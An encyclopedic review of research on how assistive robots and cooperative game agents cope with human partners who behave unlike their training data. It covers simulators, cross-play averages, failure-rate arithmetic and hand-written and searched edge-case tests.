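# Robustness of assistive agents to human behaviour outside their training data

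## Assistive agents and how people depart from their training data

An assistive agent is a robot or AI system that works with a person to achieve that person's goal. Examples include a wheelchair-mounted arm that brings a spoon to someone's mouth, a computer-controlled partner in a cooperative video game, and a chatbot that helps a customer change a booking. Such agents mostly learn from simulated people or from recordings of a few real ones, since trial and error on patients would be slow and dangerous. Some of the people they later help are taller or weaker than the people in the training data. Others divide up the work differently, stop paying attention, or change their habits after seeing what the machine does. An agent is robust to human behaviour outside its training data to the extent that it still helps in such cases.

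### Two running examples

Two test-beds from October 2019 recur in this research: a simulator of robotic care and a cooking game.

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates the physics of six care tasks, including scratching an itch. A robot arm with a small scratching tool has to reach a random spot on the right arm of a person in a wheelchair. The robot earns reward for bringing the tool close to the spot, pressing there with less than 10 newtons and making small scratching motions. It loses reward for moving fast and for pushing on other parts of the body. Each attempt lasts 20 simulated seconds. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) adapted the task so that only the person knows where the itch is. The robot senses its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and the contact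 forces, and has to infer the itch's location from how the person moves.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the cooking game, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with the tile in front. The five layouts pose different problems. For example, the players bump into each other in Cramped Room, have to agree on a way round a loop in Coordination Ring, and cannot serve a soup alone in Forced Coordination.

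*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cooking game in which both players see the whole kitchen but not each other's intentions. In one example, a player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. The agent doesn't account for this preference and adds onions to the player's tomato soup, which makes the soup worthless.

### The decision problem

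A policy is a rule that maps what an agent or person has observed to what they do next. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward, a number that scores each moment of the task. In assistance, the person and the agent share one reward, so both score badly if, for example, the person's itch goes unscratched. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner.

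Researchers write this arrangement as a two-agent decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each side chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" that neither side need see everything. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions. In symbols, with R for the robot and H for the human:

- S is the set of states, and Aᴿ and Aᴴ are the actions open to each side.
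- T(s′ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) is the probability that state s′ follows state s after those two actions.
- Ωᴿ and Ωᴴ are the observations each side can receive, and O is the rule that produces them.
- r(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) is the shared reward.

A robot policy πᴿ and a human policy πᴴ each map the observations so far to an action. Their joint score over a task of T steps is the expected total reward:

J(πᴿ, πᴴ) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜᴿ, aₜᴴ) ]

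and the best response to πᴴ is the πᴿ that makes J(πᴿ, πᴴ) as large as possible.

This is a model of assistance, and not just of two machines sharing a job, because the person can observe part of the state that the robot cannot. That part may be a goal (where the itch is), a preference (about tomatoes) or an ability. He and colleagues treat the extent of a user's motor impairment as hidden information of this kind. They also point out that in simulation the robot can learn from a reward that depends on such information, whereas with a real user it receives no reward and the person's behaviour is its only evidence of what they want. Unfamiliar behaviour can therefore take the robot into physical situations it never practised and also lead it to infer the wrong goal.

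### Where simulated people come from

To train a best response, engineers need a partner to respond to. They usually get this human model in one of three ways.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate recordings of people, fits a neural network to predict the action a recorded person took in each situation. The result resembles real people when there are enough recordings, but there seldom are. Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 usable games per kitchen. Their cloned players sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, until the researchers made any player that had not moved for three steps act at random.

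A simulated person can also learn the task alongside the robot, with both trained on the same reward. This needs no recordings, and the simulated person learns to help. A simulated patient learns, for example, to turn the arm over so that the robot can reach an itch underneath. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, the best robot scratched successfully in 54% of trials when the person held still and in 68% when robot and person had learned together. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, froze the policy of a person trained this way and trained a new robot to assist it. The robot succeeded almost every time with that simulated person but failed when the researchers varied the person's movements. Joint training produces a simulated person who always acts to help, and does so in the way that suited the robot it trained with.

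Self-play is the least resource-intensive option. The agent practises with a copy of itself in the human's place. A variant called population-based training uses several agents that learn by playing one another. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe both kinds of agent as overfitting to their training partners and generalising poorly to people.

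Recent work combines these sources. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated care recipient whom a robot helps out of a chair. They added rewards for moving like the six people they had recorded with motion capture and for moving in varied ways. The researchers state that the model covers responses to a robot that is helping roughly as expected, but not how a person recovers when the robot does something strange. They filtered such episodes out of the robot's training data and counted them as failures in evaluation.

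### Why a perfect partner is a dangerous assumption

Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, although those agents had never met a human in training either. Carroll and colleagues put the difference down to competition. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent can choose the policy with the best worst case:

v = max over πᴿ of min over πᴴ of J(πᴿ, πᴴ)

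where J is now the agent's own score. Whoever sits opposite, this policy earns at least v on average. An opponent who plays badly can only hand over extra points. In the small example that Carroll and colleagues draw, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7.

The reverse is true in cooperative games, where self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score. That score is the most the pair can get, and it guarantees no minimum if the partner does something else. In the matching cooperative example, the agent picks the branch worth 8, assuming its partner will do their part. The partner errs, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

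In the competitive case, the safety guarantee strictly holds only for an exact worst-case policy, which self-play approximates. A cooperative agent cannot rely on planning for the worst partner. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve alone, the worst partner does nothing, so the guaranteed score is zero whatever the agent does.

Another problem, besides mistakes, is that two agents that train together can settle on private signals that work perfectly between them. Carroll and colleagues cite agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which a competent human player would have no way to guess.

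### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues first tested the argument in simulation. They split their recordings of human pairs into two halves and cloned a player from each. One clone served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a real person at test time. They then compared self-play agents, agents from a population of three, and agents trained by reinforcement learning to play with the training clone. Each agent played 400-step games with the proxy.

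The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned player's score with the same partner. Agents trained with the clone did better. To check whether the proxy cooked too poorly for any team to score well, the researchers trained another agent directly with it. That agent scored well above the self-play agents, so much better scores were possible with the same proxy.

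A human model does not prevent every failure, though. When the researchers gave the cloned player to a planning algorithm instead and made both sides act deterministically, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game.

The human study had 60 participants, recruited online. Each person played all five kitchen layouts with one type of agent. Agents trained with a human model did better than both self-play and population-trained agents in three layouts, and roughly matched the better of those two in the others. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agents did significantly better than self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). Their advantage was smaller than in simulation.

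Those figures exclude 41 games that Carroll and colleagues removed before the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the recording broke off. In others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these players, who knew they were paired with an AI, were trying to find out where it would fail. When the games were included, the advantage over population training remained, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The exclusion is reasonable for comparing training methods among willing players, but it removes some of the partners who are most informative about robustness.

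The cause of the drop is also uncertain. A cloned player is erratic, so practising with one exposes an agent to more varied situations, which might help even if the clone does not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also widen experience and did no better, but they did not rule it out. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tests this in redesigned kitchens where players see only part of what is going on. In the five settings with full figures, self-play agents averaged between 145 and 194 points with their training partner, but between −81 and 36 with partners they had not trained with (cross-play). Agents that had practised from a wider range of situations also scored far lower in cross-play on most layouts. Lack of variety therefore does not fully explain the drop in the new kitchens, though this does not establish what caused it in the five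 original ones.

### What counts as a departure

Call the training distribution D: the range of human behaviour the agent met in training, with the frequency of each kind. Suppose the agent πᴿ works with partners drawn from D, and let τ stand for a course of joint behaviour, such as "the person lifts the forearm towards the tool and holds it there". Its probability in training is the average over those partners:

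p(τ) = E[ P(τ | πᴿ, πᴴ) ], with πᴴ drawn from D

A new person is out of distribution for this agent if, when working with it, they have an appreciable probability of producing behaviour with p(τ) < ε, where ε is a small threshold chosen so that partners from D seldom produce such behaviour. Exact movements never repeat, so τ has to cover a class of similar movements, and whoever runs the test has to state which differences count. He et al. settle this in the design of their experiment, by giving the training and test humans different itch positions.

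On this definition, a departure is relative to one agent's training, so the same patient's behaviour may be a departure for one robot but not for another. A departure need not cause a failure, since the agent may cope with it. The definition also does not depend on how common the behaviour is among real people, although "out of distribution" sounds like "unusual".

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) shows that even ordinary behaviour can fall outside the training data. Eight people used virtual-reality headsets to enter the simulator and interact with robots trained in Assistive Gym. The participants were able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, which is not a demanding sample. In the itch-scratching task, the Jaco, a wheelchair-mounted arm, succeeded in 48% of trials with simulated people but 0% with real people, and in one case it moved behind the wheelchair. The success rate of the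 PR2, a larger wheeled robot, fell from 35% to 25%.

The researchers traced much of the trouble to the simulated people, who all had the build of an average man or an average woman and never bent at the waist. After retraining with varied torso heights and with waist angles of up to 10 degrees in any direction, the Jaco succeeded in 62% of trials with the same participants and the PR2 in 45%. The old and new policies had scored about the same with simulated people, so testing in simulation had not revealed the problem. Height and posture did not explain every failure, since neither robot met the success criterion for washing an arm even after retraining. But leaning forward is common, so a robot that fails when someone does it was trained on narrow data.

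### Five kinds of departure

People depart from the training distribution for different reasons, and the reason affects how a good agent should respond. The itch task alone illustrates five of these reasons.

The person may lie *outside the trained range* of bodies, abilities or goals. Assistive Gym can give its simulated people a tremor of up to 20 degrees, joints with as little as a quarter of normal strength, or half the normal range of movement. A patient with a stronger tremor would fall outside that range, as would one with an itch on the upper arm if every training itch was on the forearm. In their task of helping a person up from a chair, Ban and colleagues tested robots on simulated people at four levels of strength. Robots trained only with full-strength people succeeded in 90.3% of cases, compared with 95.7% for robots trained with both full-strength and quarter-strength people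 and 94.0% for those trained only with weak people. These differences are small compared with the variation between test groups, so the order of the three is suggestive at best.

Two people with the same body and the same itch may follow different *conventions*, or settled ways of sharing out the work. One patient turns the arm to present the itchy spot to the tool, while another holds the arm still and expects the robot to move to the spot. Neither is making a mistake, but a robot that has learned to locate the itch from how the arm is turned will misjudge where the second patient's itch is. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction round the loop for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Training on a single "typical" human would not solve this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*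 (2023) reports a study of 25 people in the same kitchen, whose play showed several conventions.

A *lapse* is a gap in an otherwise cooperative person's effort, such as when a patient dozes off, looks away or lets their arm drop. A robot that relies on movement to locate an itch cannot find it while the patient is still. Joint optimisation does not produce such patients by default, because idleness earns no reward. In their 2022 work, He and colleagues produced less active patients by penalising the simulated person for effort, with larger penalties leading to less movement.

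Behaviour may also *change over time*. A patient may tire over an afternoon, or learn that the robot presses too hard and start to pull back as the tool approaches. Each movement may be familiar even though the sequence is new, and the robot may have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt in Cramped Room. Self-play agents carrying a soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person stood in it, and people learned to keep clear. The researchers suspect that this is why self-play looked less bad with real players than with the proxy, which cannot learn. If so, a fixed human model can overstate how much a rigid agent lowers the score, and it leaves out the effort people make to work around the agent.

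Lastly, a person may be *hostile* and try to make the agent fail. The project page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* describes a simulated patient, optimised to defeat the robot, that learns to hide its arm so the robot cannot reach the itch. This failure is of little use to an engineer, because few people who want a scratch would hide their arm. The page also describes a small jerk of the arm that makes the robot flail, a movement that could come from malice or a muscle spasm.

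As with the jerk, the five kinds differ by cause, but a robot detects only movements. A person's arm may lie still because they are too weak to lift it, habitually wait, are asleep, have given up on the robot, or are refusing the treatment. The robot should continue gently in the first two cases and probably stop in the others.

### Changes in appearance and surroundings

A robot with cameras can also fail when a person behaves exactly as the people in its training data did but looks different. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) warns that a policy trained on video of a human partner may rely on clothing, skin colour or body shape as cues. To make those cues unreliable, it describes altering the pixels where the partner appears, using random colours, blur or computer-generated filling. This does not widen the range of behaviour in the data, because the partner's movements stay the same.

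The formal setting distinguishes changes by which part of the model they affect. A new shirt changes the observation rule O. A higher chair or a different kitchen changes the states the person and robot start from, or how the world responds to them. A departure in the sense used above changes the human policy πᴴ. The effect of body shape depends on the task. It is mostly a matter of appearance if the robot only watches someone across a table, but it changes where the person's arm is and how it can move, which matters if the robot has to touch it.

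In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used real robots to test changes in people's behaviour separately from changes in their clothing and body shape. They recorded 164 hours of two-armed robot work with a person present. For the main comparison, which was about behaviour, they trained some robots on recordings with a person in the workspace and others on the same jobs done in an empty one. For the second group, any human movement was outside their training data. Training with a person present helped most in jobs where the person and robot worked in a shared space at the same time and the typical failure was a collision. About ten people, all at one institution, performed the human role in those recordings.

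## Average performance with unfamiliar partners

The most common measure of robustness is the average reward an agent earns in cross-play, where it is paired with partners it did not meet in training. The measure gives one number per agent and works with simulated or real partners, so researchers use it to compare most training methods for assistive agents. Interpreting that number requires knowing who the partners were and how much reward any agent could have earned with them.

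### The formula

The simplest version needs no human data. Researchers train n pairs of agents separately on the same task, so that pair i consists of a robot policy πᵢᴿ and a human policy πᵢᴴ. With J as the expected total reward, the average score with the original partners is

SP = (1/n) Σᵢ J(πᵢᴿ, πᵢᴴ)

and the average score after swapping partners is

XP = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ J(πᵢᴿ, πⱼᴴ), summed over all i ≠ j

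If all the pairs had learned the same way of dividing the work, the two averages would be about equal. A large gap, like the one in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, means the agents rely on habits that only their own partners share.

To score a single agent πᴿ, researchers fix a set of m test partners and compute

XP(πᴿ) = Σⱼ wⱼ J(πᴿ, πⱼᴴ)

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. They usually set every weight to 1/m, which counts each partner equally, however common such a person would be among real users.

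The raw score depends on the partner's ability as well as the agent's. A cook who refuses to wash plates lowers every agent's score. One remedy is to report regret, the gap between the score achievable with a partner and the score the agent achieved, but the achievable score has to be estimated. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier training method, GOAT, which uses the partner's score with a copy of itself as the estimate. This estimate can be too low, because two cooks who both refuse to wash plates will do worse than either would with a willing helper.

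### Choosing the test partners

Held-out partners are simulated players that researchers keep out of training. Researchers can test every agent with the same partners as often as necessary, so comparisons are fair and repeatable. But these partners differ only in ways that their designers thought to include. If the same learning algorithm produced the training partners, the held-out partners may also behave like them, which would make the agent look more robust than it is. For chat assistants, the held-out partner is often a language model playing the user.

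A human proxy, such as Carroll and colleagues' behaviour-cloned cook, is fitted to recordings of people, so it can reproduce hesitations and mistakes that no designer would program by hand. It is least reliable on unusual behaviour, because the recordings contain few examples of it. Unlike real players, it also cannot adapt to the agent.

Only studies with real people give direct evidence of how people react to an agent and let them report what it was like to work with. These studies are expensive, so they tend to be small and short. Their participants are volunteers who mostly want the task to go well, and researchers may exclude odd sessions, as Carroll and colleagues did.

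### One protocol from start to finish

Yang and colleagues study zero-shot coordination, or working with a new partner without practising together first. In their main test, two cooks make burritos in a kitchen laid out on a grid. Each sees only a 7 × 7 window around itself, so the partner is often out of sight. Their agent, PIP, learns to estimate where the unseen partner is and what they will do next.

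The researchers first built 24 candidate partners for each kitchen. They defined nine preferences in three groups of three. One group, for example, covers plating ingredients, washing plates and delivering dishes. A candidate gets either a bonus of 20 or a penalty of 30 for each of those actions, on top of the reward for the task. With two settings for each preference, each group gives eight combinations, so the three groups give 24 candidates. The researchers trained each candidate alongside its own best-response agent, then froze the candidate.

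They next picked 12 of the 24. Many candidates might look different but need the same kind of help, so the researchers compared the helpers. They ran each candidate with its best response five times and counted what the best response did: how often it chopped, washed, delivered and so on. After scaling, these counts form one row per candidate in a matrix Φ. The products K = ΦΦᵀ measure how similar any two rows are, and the chosen set is

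S* = the set S of 12 candidates with the largest log det K_S

where K_S keeps only the rows and columns of K that belong to S. The determinant is large when the rows point in different directions, so the rule favours partners who call for different kinds of help.

Each agent played 120 episodes per kitchen, five from each of the two starting positions with each of the 12 partners. Testing both positions matters because they can be unequal when each cook sees only part of the room.

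In the Open kitchen, PIP averaged 249.0 (standard error 12.2). GOAT averaged 165.5, and GAMMA, another method that practises with partners from a learned model, averaged 163.3. PIP also had a large lead in the Ring kitchen, where it averaged 125.8 and GOAT averaged 77.3. In the Forced-Coord kitchen, PIP had the highest mean of the seven methods, 25.4, but the runner-up averaged 24.0, and that difference is too small to distinguish them given PIP's standard error of 8.9.

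The 120 episodes come from only 12 partners. More episodes with those 12 would measure the agent's average score with them more precisely, but would give little information about how the agent would perform with other partners.

A further experiment shows how sensitive the average is to the partners' behaviour. Yang and colleagues retrained the agents with a view of the whole kitchen and let them keep that view at test time, while the 12 partners still saw only their windows. Despite the extra information, PIP's score barely changed, at 256.2, while GAMMA fell to 143.3 and GOAT to 103.0. The researchers hypothesise that a cook with a limited view sometimes searches or waits, and that agents trained among cooks who saw the whole kitchen had never encountered this behaviour. They have not tested this directly and do not explain why GOAT lost so much more than GAMMA.

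A mean over very different partners can also be hard to interpret. In a mining game, the same team tested agents with three ready-made bots, one cooperative, one uncooperative and one that mixed the two behaviours. They ran 100 episodes with each bot and reported a single mean over all 300, which was 213.5 for PIP and 171.3 for GAMMA. An agent that did very well with the cooperative bot could have a high mean even if it did badly with the uncooperative one.

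The team then recruited 66 people, each of whom played for two minutes with PIP, GOAT and GAMMA in random order, without knowing which was which. Because each person played with all three, differences in skill between people did not affect the comparison. Average rewards were 476.0 with PIP, 370.4 with GOAT and 355.7 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 liked PIP best. GOAT earned slightly more reward than GAMMA, yet participants rated it lower in all six survey categories, including predictability and adaptability. An agent that earns more reward may therefore not be better to work with, though the differences between GOAT and GAMMA are small and the researchers did not test them for significance.

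### Robots near active people

Until recently, most test suites for robot manipulation had no people in them. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has 37 simulated tabletop tasks with an animated person in the workspace. In seven cueing tasks, the person's activity shows what the robot should do. For example, when the person drinks from a cup, the robot should pour more water. In ten contribution tasks, the person does part of the job. In ten interruption tasks, the person picks up something the robot is about to grasp, and in ten co-presence tasks, the person does unrelated work nearby. Each policy was trained on 300 demonstrations per task and tested on 100 new episodes of each task. Any collision with the person counts as a failure.

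The researchers also programmed two experts as reference points. Both have the same motor skills, but only one receives full information about the person's actions and what they imply for the robot's next step. The table compares both experts with π0, a general-purpose policy pretrained on a large amount of robot data, and ACT, a smaller policy that imitates demonstrations.

| Condition | Expert with information about the person | Expert without it | π0 | ACT |
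|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Contribution | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Interruption | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Co-presence | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| All 37 tasks | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The best learned policy therefore succeeded in 19% of episodes on tasks that are almost always feasible. An overall average may hide large differences between situations. The uninformed expert averages 0.48, but it is nearly perfect when the person does unrelated work and useless when the person interrupts.

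The policies had trained on the same 37 tasks, so the test episodes were new instances of familiar kinds of behaviour. The score of 0.19 therefore does not measure performance with unfamiliar people. Much of the difficulty came from handling objects. With someone working nearby, π0 stacked bowls successfully in 93% of episodes but ranked blocks by size in only 5%.

In a separate experiment that comes closer to measuring the effect of unfamiliarity, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT on versions of the tasks without a person, where it succeeded 42% of the time. When a person was present, its success rate fell to 10%. Training on the same number of demonstrations with a person present raised it only to 15%. Most of the drop remained after the human behaviour had become familiar, which suggests that the tasks were harder with a person present or that 300 demonstrations were too few.

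The policies also ranked differently on success and safety. π0 succeeded about twice as often as ACT but hit the person about twice as often, in 20.7% of episodes compared with 10.2%.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 simulated tasks by the person's role. An instructor shows the robot what to do, for example by pointing. A collaborator shares the job, as in a handover, and an intruder interferes with it. The researchers adapted three policies to each task with 50 simulated episodes and tested them on ten other episodes. The best success rates were 0.533 with instructors, 0.500 with collaborators and 0.100 with intruders. In the intruder tasks, all three policies followed the prescribed order of steps perfectly, but they failed because they often carried on with the original plan after the person interfered.

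These samples are small. The published rates are consistent with three of the 13 tasks having an intruder. If so, the rate of 0.100 represents 3 successes in 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%.

The simulated people also move more precisely than real ones. Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 interactions and kept the 786 that passed automatic and manual checks. The checks removed physically impossible scenes and episodes in which a hand or other labelled joint missed its target region. They would probably also remove episodes in which a person points carelessly, although a robot in a home will meet many people who do.

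Song and colleagues tested how real robots handle changes in the operator's appearance. Their best policy succeeded in 75.8% of trials over six tasks when a familiar operator wore familiar clothes. The rate was 65.0% when the operator wore colours absent from the training data, and 64.2% with new operators of different builds. Each average comes from 120 trials, so chance could explain much of these modest losses. The new operators presumably also moved differently, so the last figure does not reflect build alone. Most of the extra failures were ordinary handling errors, though the robots also misread pointing gestures more often when the operator's build was new.

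In one of those tasks, a robot and a person sort waste from the same table. The average success rate stayed at 65% when a second person joined in, but it did not reflect a new kind of failure. With one person, the robot had backed away in all 43 cases where their paths conflicted. With two, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at once.

### Are real people harder than simulated ones?

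*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot scored almost the same with real people as with simulated ones. In the simulated houses, a language model plays a resident with a job, habits and a personality, who takes up a new activity every hour from 9 am to 9 pm. The robot watches the start of each activity, guesses what the resident intends and offers help with the rest. It gets feedback at the end of the day. The score is F1, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both unhelpful offers and missed chances to help.

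The researchers involved real people in two ways. Six people kept diaries of their intentions over five days, which a language model turned into tasks in the simulated house. Six people also took the resident's place live, choosing objects and movements from a list and typing their answers. With one person in one house, the robot scored 0.505 on the last day with simulated residents, 0.498 with the diaries and 0.488 with live participants. When both the people and the houses changed, the scores were 0.344, 0.322 and 0.349 respectively.

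Ma and colleagues asked the participants about this and concluded that the short live sessions had probably made them more regular than they would be at home. Participants recalled a typical week and followed it rather than deciding what to do hour by hour. The researchers also take the result as support for the variety of their simulated residents, which is generous given that there were only six participants and the lists limited what they could do. The explanation about short sessions is plausible and applies to other short studies, where an average from a brief session may overstate how well an agent will cope with the same person over a month.

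COOPERA also tests new people and new houses separately, and the robot's learning carried over better to a new house than to a new person. After working with a person in four houses, the robot scored 0.465 with them in a fifth, compared with 0.269 without that experience. After working with three people, it scored 0.343 with a fourth, compared with 0.258.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose that in 1 of 500 sessions a person does something the agent cannot handle, such as jerking an arm in a spasm. If sessions are independent, the chance that a study of 40 sessions includes no such case is

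(1 − 1/500)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

The researchers would probably never see the problem, but if the agent were then used in 10,000 sessions, about 20 people would experience it. A study would need about 1,500 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

The same reasoning limits what a perfect record can prove. If an agent gets through 40 sessions without a failure, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves

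(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.07

If a study observes no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of sessions. A study of 40 sessions with no failures is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 700 in 10,000.

Independence between sessions is a strong assumption here. A spasm may happen to anyone on any day, but a tremor or a fixed habit is specific to a person, so repeating sessions with the same people will not reveal it in others. For these traits, the sample size is the number of partners. An agent that coped with all 12 of its test partners could still fail with up to 22% of the population they came from. This bound also assumes a random sample, whereas Yang and colleagues chose their partners for variety.

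The waste-sorting robot had no collisions in 43 conflicts with one person, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 6.7%. That is higher than the 2 in 46 observed with two people, so the counts alone do not show that a second person made collisions more likely. The better evidence is that both collisions happened while two people were moving at the same time, which the training recordings could not include because each had only one person.

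### What an average is good for

Suppose two agents each encounter the same rare behaviour in one of every 500 sessions. Agent A succeeds in 90% of ordinary sessions and always fails in the rare ones. Agent B succeeds in 89% of ordinary sessions and in all the rare ones. A ranks first on overall success rate, with 89.8% against 89.0%. Over 500 sessions, A has about five fewer ordinary failures than B and one more rare failure. If every failure only leaves an itch unscratched, A is the better choice. B is better if the rare failure injures someone and is therefore more than five times as bad as an ordinary one.

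An average ranks agents correctly when each type of partner is as common in the test as among real users and the reward reflects how bad each failure is. Held-out partners rarely match real users in this way, and a plain success rate counts all failures equally. Averages are still the right way to estimate how much an agent will help a typical user, and to find out whether it depends on its training partners' habits. But they can't show that an agent is safe when someone does something unusual. Researchers need to test that by producing the unusual behaviour on purpose, and such tests sometimes rank agents differently from average reward.

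## Edge cases written by hand and found by search

Researchers have two established ways to produce unusual behaviour on purpose. A designer can write down a situation that ought to be easy and check what the agent does in it, or a program can generate thousands of situations, simulate each one and keep those that go worst. Hand-written tests have clear right answers but cover only situations the designer thought of. A search can find others, but the simulated people in them may do things real people would not.

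### Unit tests for a cooperative agent

A unit test checks software by giving it one input and comparing the output with a known right answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues applied this idea to agents that play Overcooked. They had first tried to measure robustness by having people play with the agents, but human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

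Their tests fall into three categories:

- *State tests* put the kitchen in an odd condition. A cooked soup sits on a counter, plates clutter the room, or the agent is holding something it cannot use. The right move is the same whoever the partner is.
- *Partner tests* have a right move that depends on the partner, but the present scene is enough to work it out. For example, both players hold an onion and the partner is closer to the pot, so the agent should put its own onion down.
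- *Memory tests* involve a partner whose type shows only in what they have done over several steps. The partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent should take over their share of the work.

The researchers began each test with a loose description, such as "the partner has stopped playing". They then fixed the positions of the players and objects until a human observer would find the right move obvious, and set a time limit for making it. If they couldn't make the right move obvious, they dropped the situation. They wrote several versions of each test with slightly different positions, because a learned agent may pass from one starting square but fail from the next. Finally, they found ideas for further tests by watching trained agents play and by behaving oddly as their partners. The finished suite has ten types of situation, of which five concern state, three the partner and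 two memory.

In one partner test, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a finished soup to the serving counter and will not give way. The agent passes if it moves aside in time. It needs no memory to do this, since letting the soup through is sensible with almost any partner. The test targets the tendency to stick rigidly to a route, which Carroll and colleagues saw in Cramped Room.

In one memory test, a soup is ready and the partner has left the keyboard. In any single frame, an absent player looks the same as one who is about to move, so only the partner's continued stillness shows that the agent should fetch and deliver the soup alone.

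Knott and colleagues checked that the tests were fair by running them on a hand-designed planner, which at each step lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and works out a route. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of state tests, 95% of partner tests and 75% of memory tests. The planner has almost no memory and the researchers had expected it to do badly on the memory tests, but it beat the trained agents, whose networks do have memory. An agent can apparently pass many of these tests by just doing the most useful job, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it recognises what kind of partner it has.

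### What the tests revealed about training

For the main experiments, Knott and colleagues designed four new kitchens. One, called Bottleneck, has a corridor that only one player can pass through at a time, and another, called Room, is mostly open floor. They ran each test 50 times per agent. They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 validation partners, ten of them behaviour-cloned players held out from training and ten of them planners with hand-picked settings. No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests.

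The clearest difference between test scores and average reward came from changing where training games begin. Normally every game starts from the same position. The researchers instead started each one from a moment taken at random from recordings of two people playing. This raised scores in nearly every category of test, but average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with cloned players and fell for agents trained with planners. Average reward alone would have given a designer no reason to adopt the change. In the Center Pots kitchen, however, agents trained with a planner did worse on partner tests when their training games started from varied positions.

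Training with a partner population, a set of different human models, helped with one kind of model but not the other. Agents trained with 20 cloned players did better than agents trained with one, on both the tests and average reward. With 20 planners instead of one, both measures mostly stayed the same or fell. Knott and colleagues were unsure why, but suggest that the planners varied too much for the agents to learn from. The clones differed only in the random seed used to train them, whereas the planners differed in how far they looked ahead, how often they paused and whether they stepped aside after a collision. It supports this explanation that planners with randomly chosen settings made a better population than planners picked by hand to be as different as possible. But scores also rose slowly as the population of planners grew to 500, which would be unexpected if variety alone were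 the problem.

Agents trained with a mix of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as agents trained with 20 clones, but earned a much higher average reward. The extra reward came entirely from Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues point out that the mixed population probably earned more because the validation partners were the same mixture. The average reward in this comparison therefore mostly measured how closely the training partners resembled the validation partners.

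The tests were also run on the human models. The best cloned players passed 21% of state tests, 45% of partner tests and 29% of memory tests, while planners fitted to recordings of human play passed 81%, 74% and 53% respectively. Yet their average rewards were close, at 71.8 for the clones and 77.7 for the planners. The tests were meant to be obvious to people, so a clone that fails about four in five state tests is a poor proxy for a human in those situations.

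### What a test suite leaves out

Knott and colleagues say that a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust, because untested failures may remain. They propose continually adding tests as people discover new failures, as software teams do.

A more basic restriction is that each test must have one right answer. In one test, the partner already holds a plate, so the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner's hands were empty, fetching either could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. The researchers left such cases out and suggest that later suites could accept any reasonable move. Many of the omitted cases involve people following different conventions, so the suite tests robustness to lapses and obstruction more than to differences in style.

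A test score also does not reflect how often each situation arises or how much a failure matters, so it cannot show whether the gain from varied starting positions outweighed the loss of reward they sometimes caused.

### Searching a grid of scenarios

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used quality-diversity search to find edge cases automatically. This method sorts scenarios into a grid by features the designer cares about and looks for the worst outcome in each cell. The grid can show, for example, how erratic a user can be before the robot fails. They argue against searching only for the single worst case, which is usually easy to find and unlikely to happen. Examples include a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way or, in Overcooked, a partner who stands in front of the serving counter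 for the whole game.

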